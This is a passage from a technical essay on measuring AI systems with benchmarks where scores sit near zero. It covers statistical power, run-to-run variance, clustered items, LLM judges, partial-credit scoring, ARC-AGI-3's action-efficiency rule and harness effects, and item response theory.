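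The formula also quantifies the loss of resolution in the made-up benchmark from the first section. In each row of that section's table, one model was exactly one unit of ability ahead of the other.

| Expected scores | Items needed per model |
|---|---|
| 37.8% and 62.2% | 62 |
| 7.6% and 18.2% | 150 |
| 1.1% and 2.9% | 920 |
| 0.15% and 0.41% | 6,600 |

On a small, hard benchmark, a significance test can miss most real differences, and the few it detects can look larger than they are. With only 120 items, Fisher's test would detect the difference between true rates of 1% and 3% about 6% of the time. The smallest significant gap is six items, or five percentage points, so any significant result would exaggerate the true two-point gap by a factor of at least 2.5.

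### Pairing on the same items

Models usually take the same items, so evaluators can compare them item by item. Miller shows that the variance of the difference between two scores is then

[Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)] / *n*.

The covariance is positive if the models tend to succeed on the same items, which makes the comparison more precise at no extra cost.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates how small a difference between models can be detected on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For typical models that score around 50%, an unpaired comparison can detect a difference of about 11 percentage points and a paired one a difference of about 8. If the evaluator also averages over many runs, a paired comparison can detect a difference of between 2 and 4 points.

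Pairing reduces the number of items needed by less near the floor, because there are few successes to match up. For true rates of 1% and 3%, it reduces the number from about 770 to about 385 at best, when the stronger model solves every item that the weaker one solves. If the stronger model solves only half of those items, the number is about 580, and if the two models' successes are unrelated, pairing does not reduce it.

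In the 120-item example, pairing doesn't help enough to change the conclusion. If the stronger model's four correct items include the one the weaker model solved, the models differ on three items, all in the stronger model's favour. Three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time, so the p-value is 25%. The result would be significant only if the models differed on at least six items, all in the same direction.

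### Variation between items and between runs

A score varies for two reasons. A different sample of items might be easier or harder, and the same model might give different answers on another run. If *x* is the model's chance of solving a given item, the variance of its score over *K* runs is

[Var(*x*) + E(*x*(1 − *x*))/*K*] / *n*,

where E is the average over items. More runs shrink only the second term, which is the variation between runs. The variation between items falls only if *n* grows. In an example of Miller's where *x* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, four runs halve the variance, but no number of runs can remove more than two thirds of it.

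Near the floor the split between the two terms can be extreme. Consider two models that each solve 3 of 120 items on a first run:

- The first model always solves the same three items and never solves the other 117. Further runs will give exactly the same score, so they add nothing.
- The second has a 2.5% chance on every item. All of its variation is between runs, and averaging ten runs cuts the standard error from 1.4 percentage points to 0.45.

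Running the benchmark again would usually show which kind of model it is, because the first kind would solve the same items again and the second kind would almost certainly solve different ones.

Repeated runs can also produce false confidence. If a model solves nothing in ten runs of 120 items, applying the rule of three to the 1,200 failures gives an upper limit of 0.25%. That limit is valid for the model's average success rate on these 120 items. For new items of the same kind, the limit is still about 2.5%, because 2% of the wider pool could be items that the model always solves, and the benchmark could have missed all of them by chance. Wang points out that variation between items doesn't matter when evaluators care only about a specific set of questions, such as important open problems, but most benchmarks are supposed to measure a more general skill.

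Agents' scores can vary widely between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, using three models and two sets of agent software. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. That range doesn't apply to scores near zero. With 500 items and a true rate of 2%, the score's standard deviation across runs would be at most about 0.6 points if attempts are independent, which is still almost a third of the score.

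Scores on individual tasks can vary much more. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software with scores between 0 and 1, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another. A Doubao model scored 0.10 on all three of its runs, which suggests that it consistently fails the task, but three runs are weak evidence. A model that does well on a third of runs would still do badly on all three about 30% of the time.

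Some evaluators try to remove the variation by lowering the *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Bjarnason and colleagues still found standard deviations above 1.5 points at a temperature of 0. Miller advises against lowering the temperature because it changes the behaviour the benchmark measures and can turn variation between runs into variation between items. Near the floor, it can also hide a skill that is just starting to appear. A model that answers an item correctly 3% of the time at its normal setting may never do so at a temperature of 0.

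### Items that share a source

All the intervals above assume that items are independent, but benchmarks often contain groups of related items, such as several questions about the same passage. Miller found that adjusting for this roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages.

A standard formula gives the factor by which grouping inflates the variance, known as the *design effect*:

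1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of items per group and ρ is the correlation between results on two items from the same group. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many versions of school maths problems from templates. A small maths model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when all of them came from just ten. Intervals that ignored the grouping contained the benchmark-wide score 99% of the time in the first case and 51% in the second.

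Suppose the 120 items in the running example form 12 groups of ten, with a within-group correlation of ρ = 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 120 items give about as much information as 32 independent ones. After a score of zero, the rule of three then gives an upper limit of roughly 9%, instead of the 2.5% for 120 independent items.

The value of ρ can't be estimated from the results of a model that fails every task. The adjusted standard error, like the ordinary one, is zero when every result is the same. Qiu therefore estimates ρ from earlier results. On SWE-bench Verified, results from ten randomly chosen systems predicted, to within 3%, how much grouping would change the spread of a typical system's score, as long as the tasks came from at least two code repositories. But Qiu included only systems that solved between 10% and 90% of the tasks, so the correlation could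 be different for a system near the floor. Trying several values of ρ and reporting how much the limit changes would be safer.

### Choosing the best of many configurations

Besides prompts, evaluators may try several settings or versions of the software that runs an agent (its *scaffold*) and report the best result. Some of these choices have real effects. Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. But some differences may be noise, as when Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. One model's average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, which was not a statistically significant difference.

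The best score from several configurations tends to exceed the model's true rate even when the configurations are equally good, just as the best of many random guessers tends to beat chance. Suppose a model attempts 120 items under each of ten configurations, with a true solve rate of 1% in each and independent results. Its best run will solve 3.1 items on average, for a score of 2.6%. At least one run will solve four or more items 28% of the time, and the Wilson and Bayesian intervals for four successes both exclude the true rate.

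A common remedy is to choose the configuration on one set of items and report its score on another. This works poorly at the floor. If the evaluator uses 60 of the 120 items to choose, a configuration with a true rate of 1% will solve at most one of them 88% of the time, so the choice is close to random. Fixing the configuration in advance would usually be better, as would choosing it on easier items of the same kind and hoping that the advantage carries over. If neither is possible, readers at least need to know how many configurations the evaluator tried. When models are compared, one may also have had more tuning than another, and Epoch AI recommends a standard scaffold for such comparisons.

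### When a model does the grading

Many benchmarks of open-ended writing have no answer key, so another language model grades each response, for example from 0 to 5. A judge that is equally lenient to every system raises all the scores without changing the differences between them. But if the judge favours particular systems, the comparison is biased, and adding more items won't remove that bias.

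Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, estimated the size of this problem from 350,000 judgments. Nine judges each graded 42 systems (14 models with three prompts each) three times on items from three public benchmarks, and a similar panel on a fourth set chosen to separate systems well. The error variance of a system's score is

σ²(item)/*I* + σ²(judge)/*J* + σ²(both)/(*IJ*) + σ²(run)/(*IJR*),

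for *I* items, *J* judges and *R* runs. The first two variances describe how far particular items and particular judges favour some systems over others, the third covers combinations of item and judge, and the last is variation between repeated gradings. With one judge, the second term stays the same however many items there are.

Anand's *minimum detectable difference* is 1.96 × √2 times the square root of this error variance. With 30 items, one judge and one run, it was 0.58 points for AlpacaEval 2, 0.63 for MT-Bench, 0.71 for Arena-Hard and 1.24 for the specially chosen set. Even with unlimited items, it would be between 0.40 and 1.09 points. The median improvement in 60 published results that Anand converted to the same scale was 0.28 points. The 17 improvements reported on MT-Bench itself provide the strongest comparison, and all were smaller than that benchmark's minimum detectable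 difference.

The term "minimum detectable difference" is slightly too strong, since a true difference of exactly this size would reach significance only about half the time. For 80% power, the figures should be about 43% larger, which raises MT-Bench's from 0.63 to 0.90. But the nine judges included a deliberately weak one and an outdated one, so a panel of current models would probably detect smaller differences. The figures are also averages over all the systems. Judges may disagree less about a system whose responses nearly all deserve a 0, so the minimum detectable difference could be smaller at the bottom of the scale.

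Judges disagreed much less when Anand asked them which of two responses was better instead of asking for a score. One judge was then enough for a reliable ranking, but a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first. When a single judge compared the responses in both orders, the minimum detectable difference in win rate was still 19.1 percentage points for 30 items and 10.1 points for 500.

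## How the scoring rule hides or shows differences near zero

Many benchmarks use all-or-nothing scoring, which gives credit for a task only when every part is correct. Suppose a task has 20 steps and an agent gets each one right independently with probability *p*. Its chance of completing the task is *p*^20.

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.08% |
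| 0.80 | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 82% |

Suppose each task in a benchmark has 20 steps, and an agent gets credit only if it completes every step correctly. If the steps are independent, raising the agent's reliability per step from 0.70 to 0.80 adds about one percentage point to its expected score, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 24. On a benchmark of 100 such tasks, an agent with a reliability of 0.70 would score zero in 92% of runs, and one with 0.80 would do so in 31%. If both agents attempted every step and the grader recorded each one, they would average 1,400 and 1,600 correct steps out of 2,000, a gap that sampling noise would almost never hide. Researchers disagree about how far this kind of all-or-nothing scoring explains abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger models.

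### When the steps depend on each other

The formula requires the probability of getting each step right *given that all earlier steps succeeded*. An agent's average reliability can be a poor substitute.

An agent with an average reliability of 0.90 will complete 42% of the tasks if its reliability is 0.99 on half of them and 0.81 on the other half, compared with the 12% in the table. Agents can also notice and repair mistakes. If an agent with a reliability of 0.90 fixed half of its errors before they mattered, its effective reliability would be 0.95 and it would complete 36%.

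A single hard step has the opposite effect. With 19 steps at 0.99 and one at 0.01, the average reliability is 94%. Raising that to the 20th power gives a success rate of about 30%, but the real rate is 0.8%. The steps are still independent, but they aren't equally hard.

Human players show both patterns on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released in March 2026. It consists of 135 small games without instructions. Players have to work out each game's rules and goal, and they complete its levels in order. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results of 342 attempts at the 25 public games by people who had never seen them. In the game cd82, eight of 11 players finished all six levels, and nobody stopped after three, four or five. Players who understood the game early on could finish it. In lf52, four players finished all ten levels and another four finished nine. All-or-nothing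 scoring would give the four who finished nine levels the same score as the players who finished only one.

### How ARC-AGI-3 calculates a score

ARC-AGI-3 gives some credit for unfinished games, but it also takes account of how many actions the player used. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the AI system finishes it in *a* actions, the level's score is

(*h*/*a*)²,

up to a cap. A level that the system doesn't finish scores zero. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, gives the example of a level with a baseline of 10 actions. A system that takes 10 actions earns 100%, one that takes 20 earns 25%, and one that takes 100 earns 1%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for as long as it likes between moves.

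A game's score is a weighted average over its levels, where each level's weight is its number. In a five-level game the weights add up to 15, so a system that finishes only the first level, at human pace, scores 1/15, or 6.7%, and one that finishes only the first four scores at most 10/15, or 66.7%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

A total of 0.5% therefore doesn't mean that the system solved 0.5% of the levels. The table shows three made-up results that score about 0.5% on 55 games of five levels each.

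| What the system does | Levels finished | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes the first level of four games at human pace | 4 of 275 (1.5%) | 0.48% |
| Finishes one whole game with 1.9 times the human actions | 5 of 275 (1.8%) | 0.50% |
| Finishes the first level of every game with 3.65 times the human actions | 55 of 275 (20%) | 0.50% |

The third system has learned something about every game, and the first has learned almost nothing about 51 of them.

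Misreadings of these scores are easy to find. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* took GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% to mean that the model solved fewer than one in ten games, and added that people reliably score above 90%. But OpenAI estimates from the published game logs that the average human tester would score 48%. When ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two people finished each one. In the public data, players finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%).

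### The April 2026 rescoring

Published descriptions of the rule differ because ARC Prize changed it three weeks after launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the original version, in which the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players and a level could score at most 100%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) dates the change to April 14. Since then the baseline has been the median player on each level, and a level can score up to 115%.

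ARC Prize changed the baseline because using one of the best players to set it made luck too important. On at least one level, an unlucky early choice could put the minimum number of actions out of reach. ARC Prize changed the cap because a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still scored below 100%. Extra credit on some levels can now make up for a weak one, though a system still has to finish every level of a game to get 100% for it.

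Suppose five people finish a level in 20, 25, 40, 50 and 60 actions. The old baseline would be 25 actions and the new one 40. An AI system that took 100 actions would score 6.25% under the old baseline and 16% under the new one. But if only two or three people finish a level, the baseline stays the same, because ARC Prize uses the slower of the two middle players when the number of players is even. The change therefore matters less on levels that few people can finish.

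*ARC-AGI-3* reports a top launch score of 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and 0.25% for Claude Opus 4.6. A change of baseline alone could close a gap of this size. The two models would tie if the baseline were 22% higher on the levels that Opus 4.6 finished and unchanged on the levels that Gemini finished. The launch scores are therefore weak evidence about which model was better at these games.

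ARC Prize put the overall effect of the new rule at about half a percentage point. That is negligible for a system that scores 60%, but it is more than the launch score of any of the models above. Scores plotted from the launch onward are therefore comparable only if they all use the same version of the rule. Results on the public games are also harder to compare over time, because 15 of the 25 games got new versions on the same day as the rule change.

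### What random play earns

In the summer of 2025, ARC Prize published a preview of ARC-AGI-3 with three public and three private games, ahead of the full release. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) tested several agents on it with up to 4,000 actions per game. On the private games, an agent that acted at random solved six levels, while one built on a language model solved five. The language model agent therefore did no better than the effective floor, although five levels might have looked like a modest start without the random agent for comparison.

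For the full release, the designers tried to lower that floor. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a test in which a random player takes a million steps and must not beat any level after the first. The designers also aimed for levels that random play solves less than once in 10,000 attempts. They accepted a higher rate on the first level of each game, which serves as a tutorial. In the public game ls20, a random player wins the first level once in 355 attempts.

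The scoring rule lowers the floor further. If a random agent needs 1,000 actions for a level with a human baseline of 20, it earns (20/1,000)², or 0.04% of the credit for that level. In an official run it would earn nothing, because ARC Prize stops a system once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. These limits make random play unlikely to earn much on the private games, but measuring its score would require running a random agent through the whole benchmark.

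The public games are a weaker test. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) sorts all 25 by the strategy that solves them and argues that simple rules of thumb are enough to complete every one. ARC Prize doesn't accept scores on the public games as a measure of progress, partly because the games are easier than the private ones and partly because developers can tune their systems to them.

### From under 1% to 62.7%, or 99.9%

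Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose off the floor within months. On the private games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.16% for that model on July 24. GPT-6 Astra followed on September 3 with two very different results.

The difference came from the *harness*, the software that passes information between the model and the game. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it select notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses the model developer's own features. For Astra, these preserve its hidden reasoning between moves and condense the history when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for each level of reasoning effort.

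| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness.

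The harness also matters for the earlier low scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI changed both settings, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its model is better than its score, but other researchers have since found larger effects.

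*VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) started from the same 13.3%. Showing Sol pictures of the game instead of grids of numbers raised its score to 47.3%. Adding higher limits on actions and time, a continuous conversation and two note files then raised it to 70.1%. When the model could also look back at any earlier frame and read exact pixel values, it scored 99.0%. With the complete harness, grids of numbers worked about as well as pictures, so the format mattered mainly when the model had little other help.

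These public games are easier than the private ones, and the researchers could study them, so a similar harness might raise scores less on the private games. But the results make it hard to read a score of 7.8% or 0.4% as a limit on what the model could do, because each score depends on both the model and the particular harness.

### The argument over counting actions

Penalising brute force is most justified in a benchmark meant to measure learning. A program can get through a level by trying everything until something works, without understanding the game. The top two entries in the 2025 preview competition relied on searching as many actions as possible, and the winner completed 18 levels. If the score only counted finished levels, a program that relied on search could outrank one that worked out the rules.

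*ARC-AGI-3* argues for squaring the ratio of human actions to system actions because a linear rule would give 50% to a system that takes twice as many actions as a person, making it look closer to human performance than it is. Squaring lowers this score to 25%. It spreads out the scores of systems fairly close to the human baseline but pushes those of weaker systems together. An agent that finishes only the first level of every five-level game would score 0.27% if it took five times the human number of actions, and 0.42% if it took four times. Under a linear rule, the same improvement would be from 1.3% to 1.7%.

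momom2, a commenter on the launch paper, makes a harsher criticism. On this view the score punishes anything below human performance so heavily that it is close to pass or fail. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes a related consequence, that the rule strongly favours planning over trial and error. Some trial and error is unavoidable in a game without instructions, and an action that teaches the player something costs as much as a wasted one.

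The limit of five times the human actions bounds how much progress the square could have hidden at launch. Any level that a system finishes in an official run earns at least (1/5)², or 4%. A system with a total of 0.5% can therefore have finished at most 12.5% of the levels, using the benchmark's heavier weights for later levels. Without the square, its score would have been at most 2.5%. So the rule could have hidden a fivefold difference between two of the launch models, which is a serious loss of resolution. But it can't explain why they scored so far below people, because they left most levels unfinished and an unfinished level earns nothing with or without the square.

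The square has also mattered less for strong systems than ARC Prize's designers expected. They found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, whereas they had predicted that AI systems would need many more actions than people even on games they could solve. With the Provider Adapter harness and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels. The score of a system like this depends mostly on how many levels it finishes.

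For weaker or more exploratory agents, though, it helps to report several measures together. *OPINE-World* (2026) does this for an agent that writes small programs to model each game. The table shows the full agent, a version without its exploration component, and a version that sometimes explores at random, each with 400 actions per public game. The last row is an unverified result that the AI company Symbolica (2026) published for its own agent in March.

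| Agent | Games finished | Levels finished | Efficiency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPINE-World, full | 13 of 25 (52%) | 141 of 183 (77%) | 66.0% |
| OPINE-World, no exploration component | 8 of 25 (32%) | 115 of 183 (63%) | 53.0% |
| OPINE-World, partly random exploration | 7 of 25 (28%) | 106 of 183 (58%) | 39.5% |
| Symbolica's agent | 7 of 25 (28%) | 113 of 182 (62%) | 36.1% |

The second and third agents finished almost the same number of games, but their efficiency scores are more than 13 points apart, mostly because one of them wastes more moves. Symbolica's agent finished more levels than the agent above it but has a lower efficiency score. The stricter rule that applied in March may explain part of this, so we can't tell from the last two scores which agent played better.

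### Rubrics, subquestions and step counts

Other benchmarks recover lost information by grading parts of a task. AA-Briefcase, from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, gives models office projects that would take people several weeks, with thousands of emails, chat threads and data files to search. Graders check each result against the criteria in a rubric. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, Claude Fable 5 had the highest share of criteria met in June 2026, but it met every criterion on only 3% of the 91 tasks. That is about three tasks, so a model that fully solved only one could easily be just as good.

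If every task had 20 independent criteria, a model that met each with a probability of 84% would fully solve 3% of the tasks. A model can therefore meet most of the criteria and still get a strict score of 3%. The actual tasks vary more in difficulty. No model met more than half of the criteria on 31 of them, while models failed others because of a few details. The Decoder reports that weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable results, and that stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details scattered across several sources. All-or-nothing scoring gives both kinds of failure a zero. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released new flagship models since June, so the 3% score is probably out of date.

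ZeroBench is a set of 100 very hard questions about images, broken down into 334 easier subquestions. None of the 20 models tested for its launch in February 2025 answered a main question correctly, so only the subquestions could show differences between them. But a model can answer every subquestion and still fail to combine the answers, which is the ability the main score is meant to test.

The UK's AI Security Institute counts how many steps an agent completes in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Suppose an agent works through the steps in order and stops at its first failure.

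| Reliability per step | Chance of finishing all 32 steps | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.001% | 2.3 |
| 0.80 | 0.08% | 4.0 |
| 0.90 | 3.4% | 8.7 |
| 0.95 | 19% | 15.3 |

Ten runs would almost certainly show no complete attacks for either of the first two agents, but the average number of steps completed would begin to separate them. But the steps in a real network vary in difficulty, so moving from step 4 to step 8 may take much less skill than moving from step 8 to step 9. An agent that gets stuck early also never shows what it could have done on later steps.

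Partial scores, however, are easy to misread as completion rates. OSWorld 2.0, a test of agents that operate a computer, can give credit for part of a task. An agent that gets 70% of the way through every task would score 70% under such a rule without finishing any. Anyone reporting a headline score on such a benchmark needs to state which scoring rule they used.

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects in areas such as design and video, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the results. At its launch in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects. The evaluators also compared agents' results in pairs, which produces a ranking even when a client would reject both. But the ranking doesn't measure how far either result is from acceptable, so an agent could rise steadily by producing better work that a client would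 still reject.

### Does partial credit predict success?

The main objection to all of these methods is that they may reward steps that never lead to success. Suppose each task has 20 steps. An agent that always completes the first 12 and then gets stuck scores 60% with partial credit and 0% with all-or-nothing scoring. An agent that finishes 5% of the tasks but gives up after three steps on the rest scores 19% with partial credit and 5% with all-or-nothing scoring. The second agent should rank higher for anyone who needs finished work or wants to know whether a dangerous task is within reach, but partial credit ranks it lower.

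The human results on ARC-AGI-3 show that partial completion predicts finishing much better in some games than in others. In cd82, all eight players who completed three of the six levels went on to finish the game. In lf52, only four of the eight players who completed nine of the ten levels finished, and in bp35, only two of the six who completed eight of the nine levels did. Completing half the levels in cd82 was therefore a better sign of success than completing nearly all of them in bp35. The numbers are small and AI systems may get stuck in other places, but a scoring rule that gives equal credit for equal fractions would not reflect this difference at all.

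Showing that systems with more partial credit also finish more tasks isn't enough. The full OPINE-World agent led on both levels and games, for example, but the two measures are bound to be related because an agent can't finish a game without finishing its levels. A prediction made in advance would be better evidence. Researchers could record partial scores for systems that have never completed a set of tasks, then test whether those scores predict which tasks a later model, or the same model with a better harness, completes first. The partial scores should also predict this better than a general measure of ability does, since stronger models tend to do better at most things.

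A result from the launch of ARC-AGI-3 illustrates what such a test would need to detect. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on two public games, tr87 and bp35, with the official setup. With a harness that researchers at Duke University had built for other games, it scored 97.1% on tr87 and still 0.0% on bp35. The official scores didn't show that the model was close to succeeding on tr87 but not on bp35. A useful partial score would have been higher on tr87 than on bp35 even with the official setup.

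An experiment on individual steps could provide more direct evidence. Evaluators can start some runs just after a given step. If the agent then finishes more often than it does from the beginning, the step was a real obstacle to success. If it still never finishes, credit for that step may accurately record what the agent did, but it is weak evidence of how close the agent is to completing the task. Evaluators should also score a null agent with the same partial-credit rule, because the first steps of a task are often the ones a system can complete by accident. Steps that pass these tests can also help estimate success rates too low to observe directly.

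## How item difficulty limits what a benchmark can distinguish

A better scoring rule doesn't help much if nearly every item is far too hard for the system being tested. Item response theory, the source of the ability curve in the first section, lets evaluators calculate how much a set of items can reveal about a system of a given ability.

### Ability and difficulty on one scale

The theory places systems and items on a single scale. In its simplest form, the one-parameter model, a system of ability θ solves an item of difficulty *b* with probability

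P = σ(θ − *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

The unit of the scale is the *logit*, and each extra logit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. A system whose ability is three logits below an item's difficulty solves it 4.7% of the time.

Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, apply a fuller version from educational testing to AI systems:

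P = *c* + (1 − *c*) σ(*a*(θ − *b*)).

The *discrimination* *a* is the steepness of the curve, as before. A negative value means that stronger systems do worse on the item, which is a good reason to check its answer key. The *guessing* parameter *c*, usually the chance score, is the success rate of a system with very low ability. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo consider the guessing parameter inappropriate for tasks like video games, where a random player should score poorly.

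Researchers don't know the abilities or difficulties in advance, so they estimate both from a table of which systems solved which items. One method starts with rough abilities, such as each system's number of correct answers. It estimates the item parameters from these abilities, then re-estimates the abilities from the item parameters, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. The zero point of the scale is a convention, because adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would change none of the predictions. The estimates can also change if a different group of systems takes the test.

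### How much an item reveals

Evaluators learn almost nothing about a system's ability from an item it is sure to solve, or from one it is sure to fail. *Item information* measures how much an item narrows the estimate at a given ability. In the one-parameter model it is

P(1 − P),

which is largest when P is one half. With discrimination and guessing it becomes

*a*² × ((P − *c*) / (1 − *c*))² × (1 − P) / P.

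Information adds up over independent items, and the standard error of the estimated ability is approximately 1/√(total information).

Suppose a benchmark has 100 items of equal difficulty, with *a* = 1. If their difficulty matches the system's ability, each item contributes 0.25 units of information, the total is 25, and the standard error is 0.2 logits. If the items are three logits too hard, each contributes only 0.045 and the standard error rises to 0.47 logits. If they are also four-option multiple-choice questions, each contributes 0.0056 and the standard error is about 1.3 logits.

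| Difficulty above ability, in logits | Expected score, no guessing | Standard error | Expected score, four options | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.20 | 62.5% | 0.26 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 0.23 | 45.2% | 0.34 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 0.31 | 33.9% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 0.47 | 28.6% | 1.33 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.75 | 26.3% | 3.33 |

If the items are three logits too hard, an evaluator would need about 550 open-answer items or 4,400 four-option items to get the error back down to 0.2 logits.

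Hard multiple-choice tests lose resolution fastest because most correct answers are lucky guesses. In the fourth row, the system gets about 29 of 100 questions right but knows the answers to only about five, and the score doesn't show which five. Let *p* = σ(θ − *b*) be the chance that it knows an answer. When *p* is small, the information in an open-answer item is close to *p*, while in a four-option item it is roughly 3*p*². Each extra logit of difficulty therefore divides the information by about 2.7 for an open-answer item and by about 7.4 for a four-option item. Correcting the score for chance doesn't recover the lost information.

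Making answers harder to guess reduces the error. When questions are three logits too hard for the system, offering ten options instead of four would lower the error from 1.33 to 0.86, and a 1% chance of guessing correctly would lower it to 0.52. Including a few easier questions would also help. If an evaluator replaced ten of the 100 four-option questions with questions matched to the system's ability, the error would fall from 1.33 to 0.71, and those ten would provide three quarters of the information.

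Highly discriminating items measure a system more precisely than ordinary items only when their difficulty is close to the system's ability. A hundred open-answer items with *a* = 2 give an error of 0.10 when matched to the system, half that of ordinary items. When the items are three logits too hard, the error is 1.0, about twice that of equally hard ordinary items.

### Systems that fail everything and items that nobody solves

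The standard error formula is least reliable where information is scarce, and sometimes there is no ability estimate to apply it to. The usual estimation method, *maximum likelihood*, chooses the ability that makes the observed answers most probable. If a system fails every item, the probability of that result is the product of (1 − P) over all the items. This product keeps rising towards 1 as θ falls, so no finite ability maximizes it.

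Similarly, an item that every system fails has no finite maximum-likelihood difficulty, since a higher difficulty always fits the results better. With guessing, even a score above zero can have no finite maximum-likelihood ability. On 100 equally hard four-option questions, this is true of any score of 25 or less, because a system with no knowledge would be expected to score 25. The system in the table's fourth row would score 25 or less in about a quarter of runs.

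A Bayesian analysis avoids infinite estimates by starting from a prior. A common choice is a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which makes extreme abilities improbable before the test begins. Suppose a system fails 100 open-answer items of difficulty 0. With this prior, its most probable ability is −3.4 logits. The same test results give an estimate of −4.5 if the prior's standard deviation is 2, and −5.2 if it is 3.

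The standard prior can also make the ability estimate too high. An ability of −3.4 implies a success rate of 3.4% on these items, which is above the 3% upper limit that the rule of three gives for 100 failures. Anyone who reports an ability for a system that scored zero therefore needs to state the prior, and preferably how much the estimate changes under a different one. A prior also can't distinguish two systems that both failed every item.

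### Benchmarks as distributions over difficulty

Real benchmarks contain items of many difficulties. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) estimated the difficulty of every item in 25 benchmarks, covering mathematics, coding, agent tasks, logic, science, medicine and instruction-following. They ran 12 open models, with 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters, on 21 of the benchmarks and used results from a public leaderboard for the four agent benchmarks. They fitted the one-parameter model, with a guessing term for multiple-choice items and the standard prior described above. They then rescaled the difficulties within each benchmark so that the easiest item was at 0 and the hardest at 1.

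Their first measure, *difficulty distribution mismatch*, compares these difficulties with a target distribution. If the target is an even spread, the mismatch is

(1/*n*) Σ |*z*ᵢ − (*i* − ½)/*n*|,

where *z*ᵢ is the difficulty of the *i*th easiest of *n* items. For example, four items might have difficulties of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1. An even spread would put them at 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, so the items are on average 0.24 away from their targets.

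Sun and colleagues prove that the mismatch limits how much a benchmark can distort the gap between two models' success rates. If that gap changes by at most *L* for each unit of difficulty, the gap on the benchmark differs from the gap on the target distribution by at most *L* times the mismatch. MATH-500, a set of competition problems, has a mismatch of 0.164, so with *L* = 1 its measured gap could be off by about 16 percentage points in the worst case.

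Ten of the 25 benchmarks had a mismatch of at least 0.10. ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, had the highest at 0.178, and CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, had the lowest at 0.036. A benchmark for strong systems should have many hard items, so an uneven distribution isn't necessarily a flaw. The even spread is a default for when nobody knows at which difficulties two models will differ. Whether a spread is even also depends on the scale, since difficulties spread evenly in logits would not be spread evenly in success rates.

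There is some evidence that the mismatch affects rankings. Sun and colleagues removed items from eight mathematics benchmarks to make the item difficulties more even, then compared each benchmark's ranking of the 12 models with a ranking based on the other seven. The average rank correlation rose from 0.890 to 0.930, while removing the same number of items at random gave 0.895. More than half of the improvement came from one benchmark, Minerva-Math, where the correlation rose from 0.601 to 0.790, and three of the eight benchmarks did not improve.

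### Gains that fit inside a gap

The second measure is the largest gap between neighbouring difficulties. Imagine that training raises a model's success rate by at least some fixed amount on every item within a range of difficulty, and that an evaluator tests the model many times before and after. Sun and colleagues prove two results:

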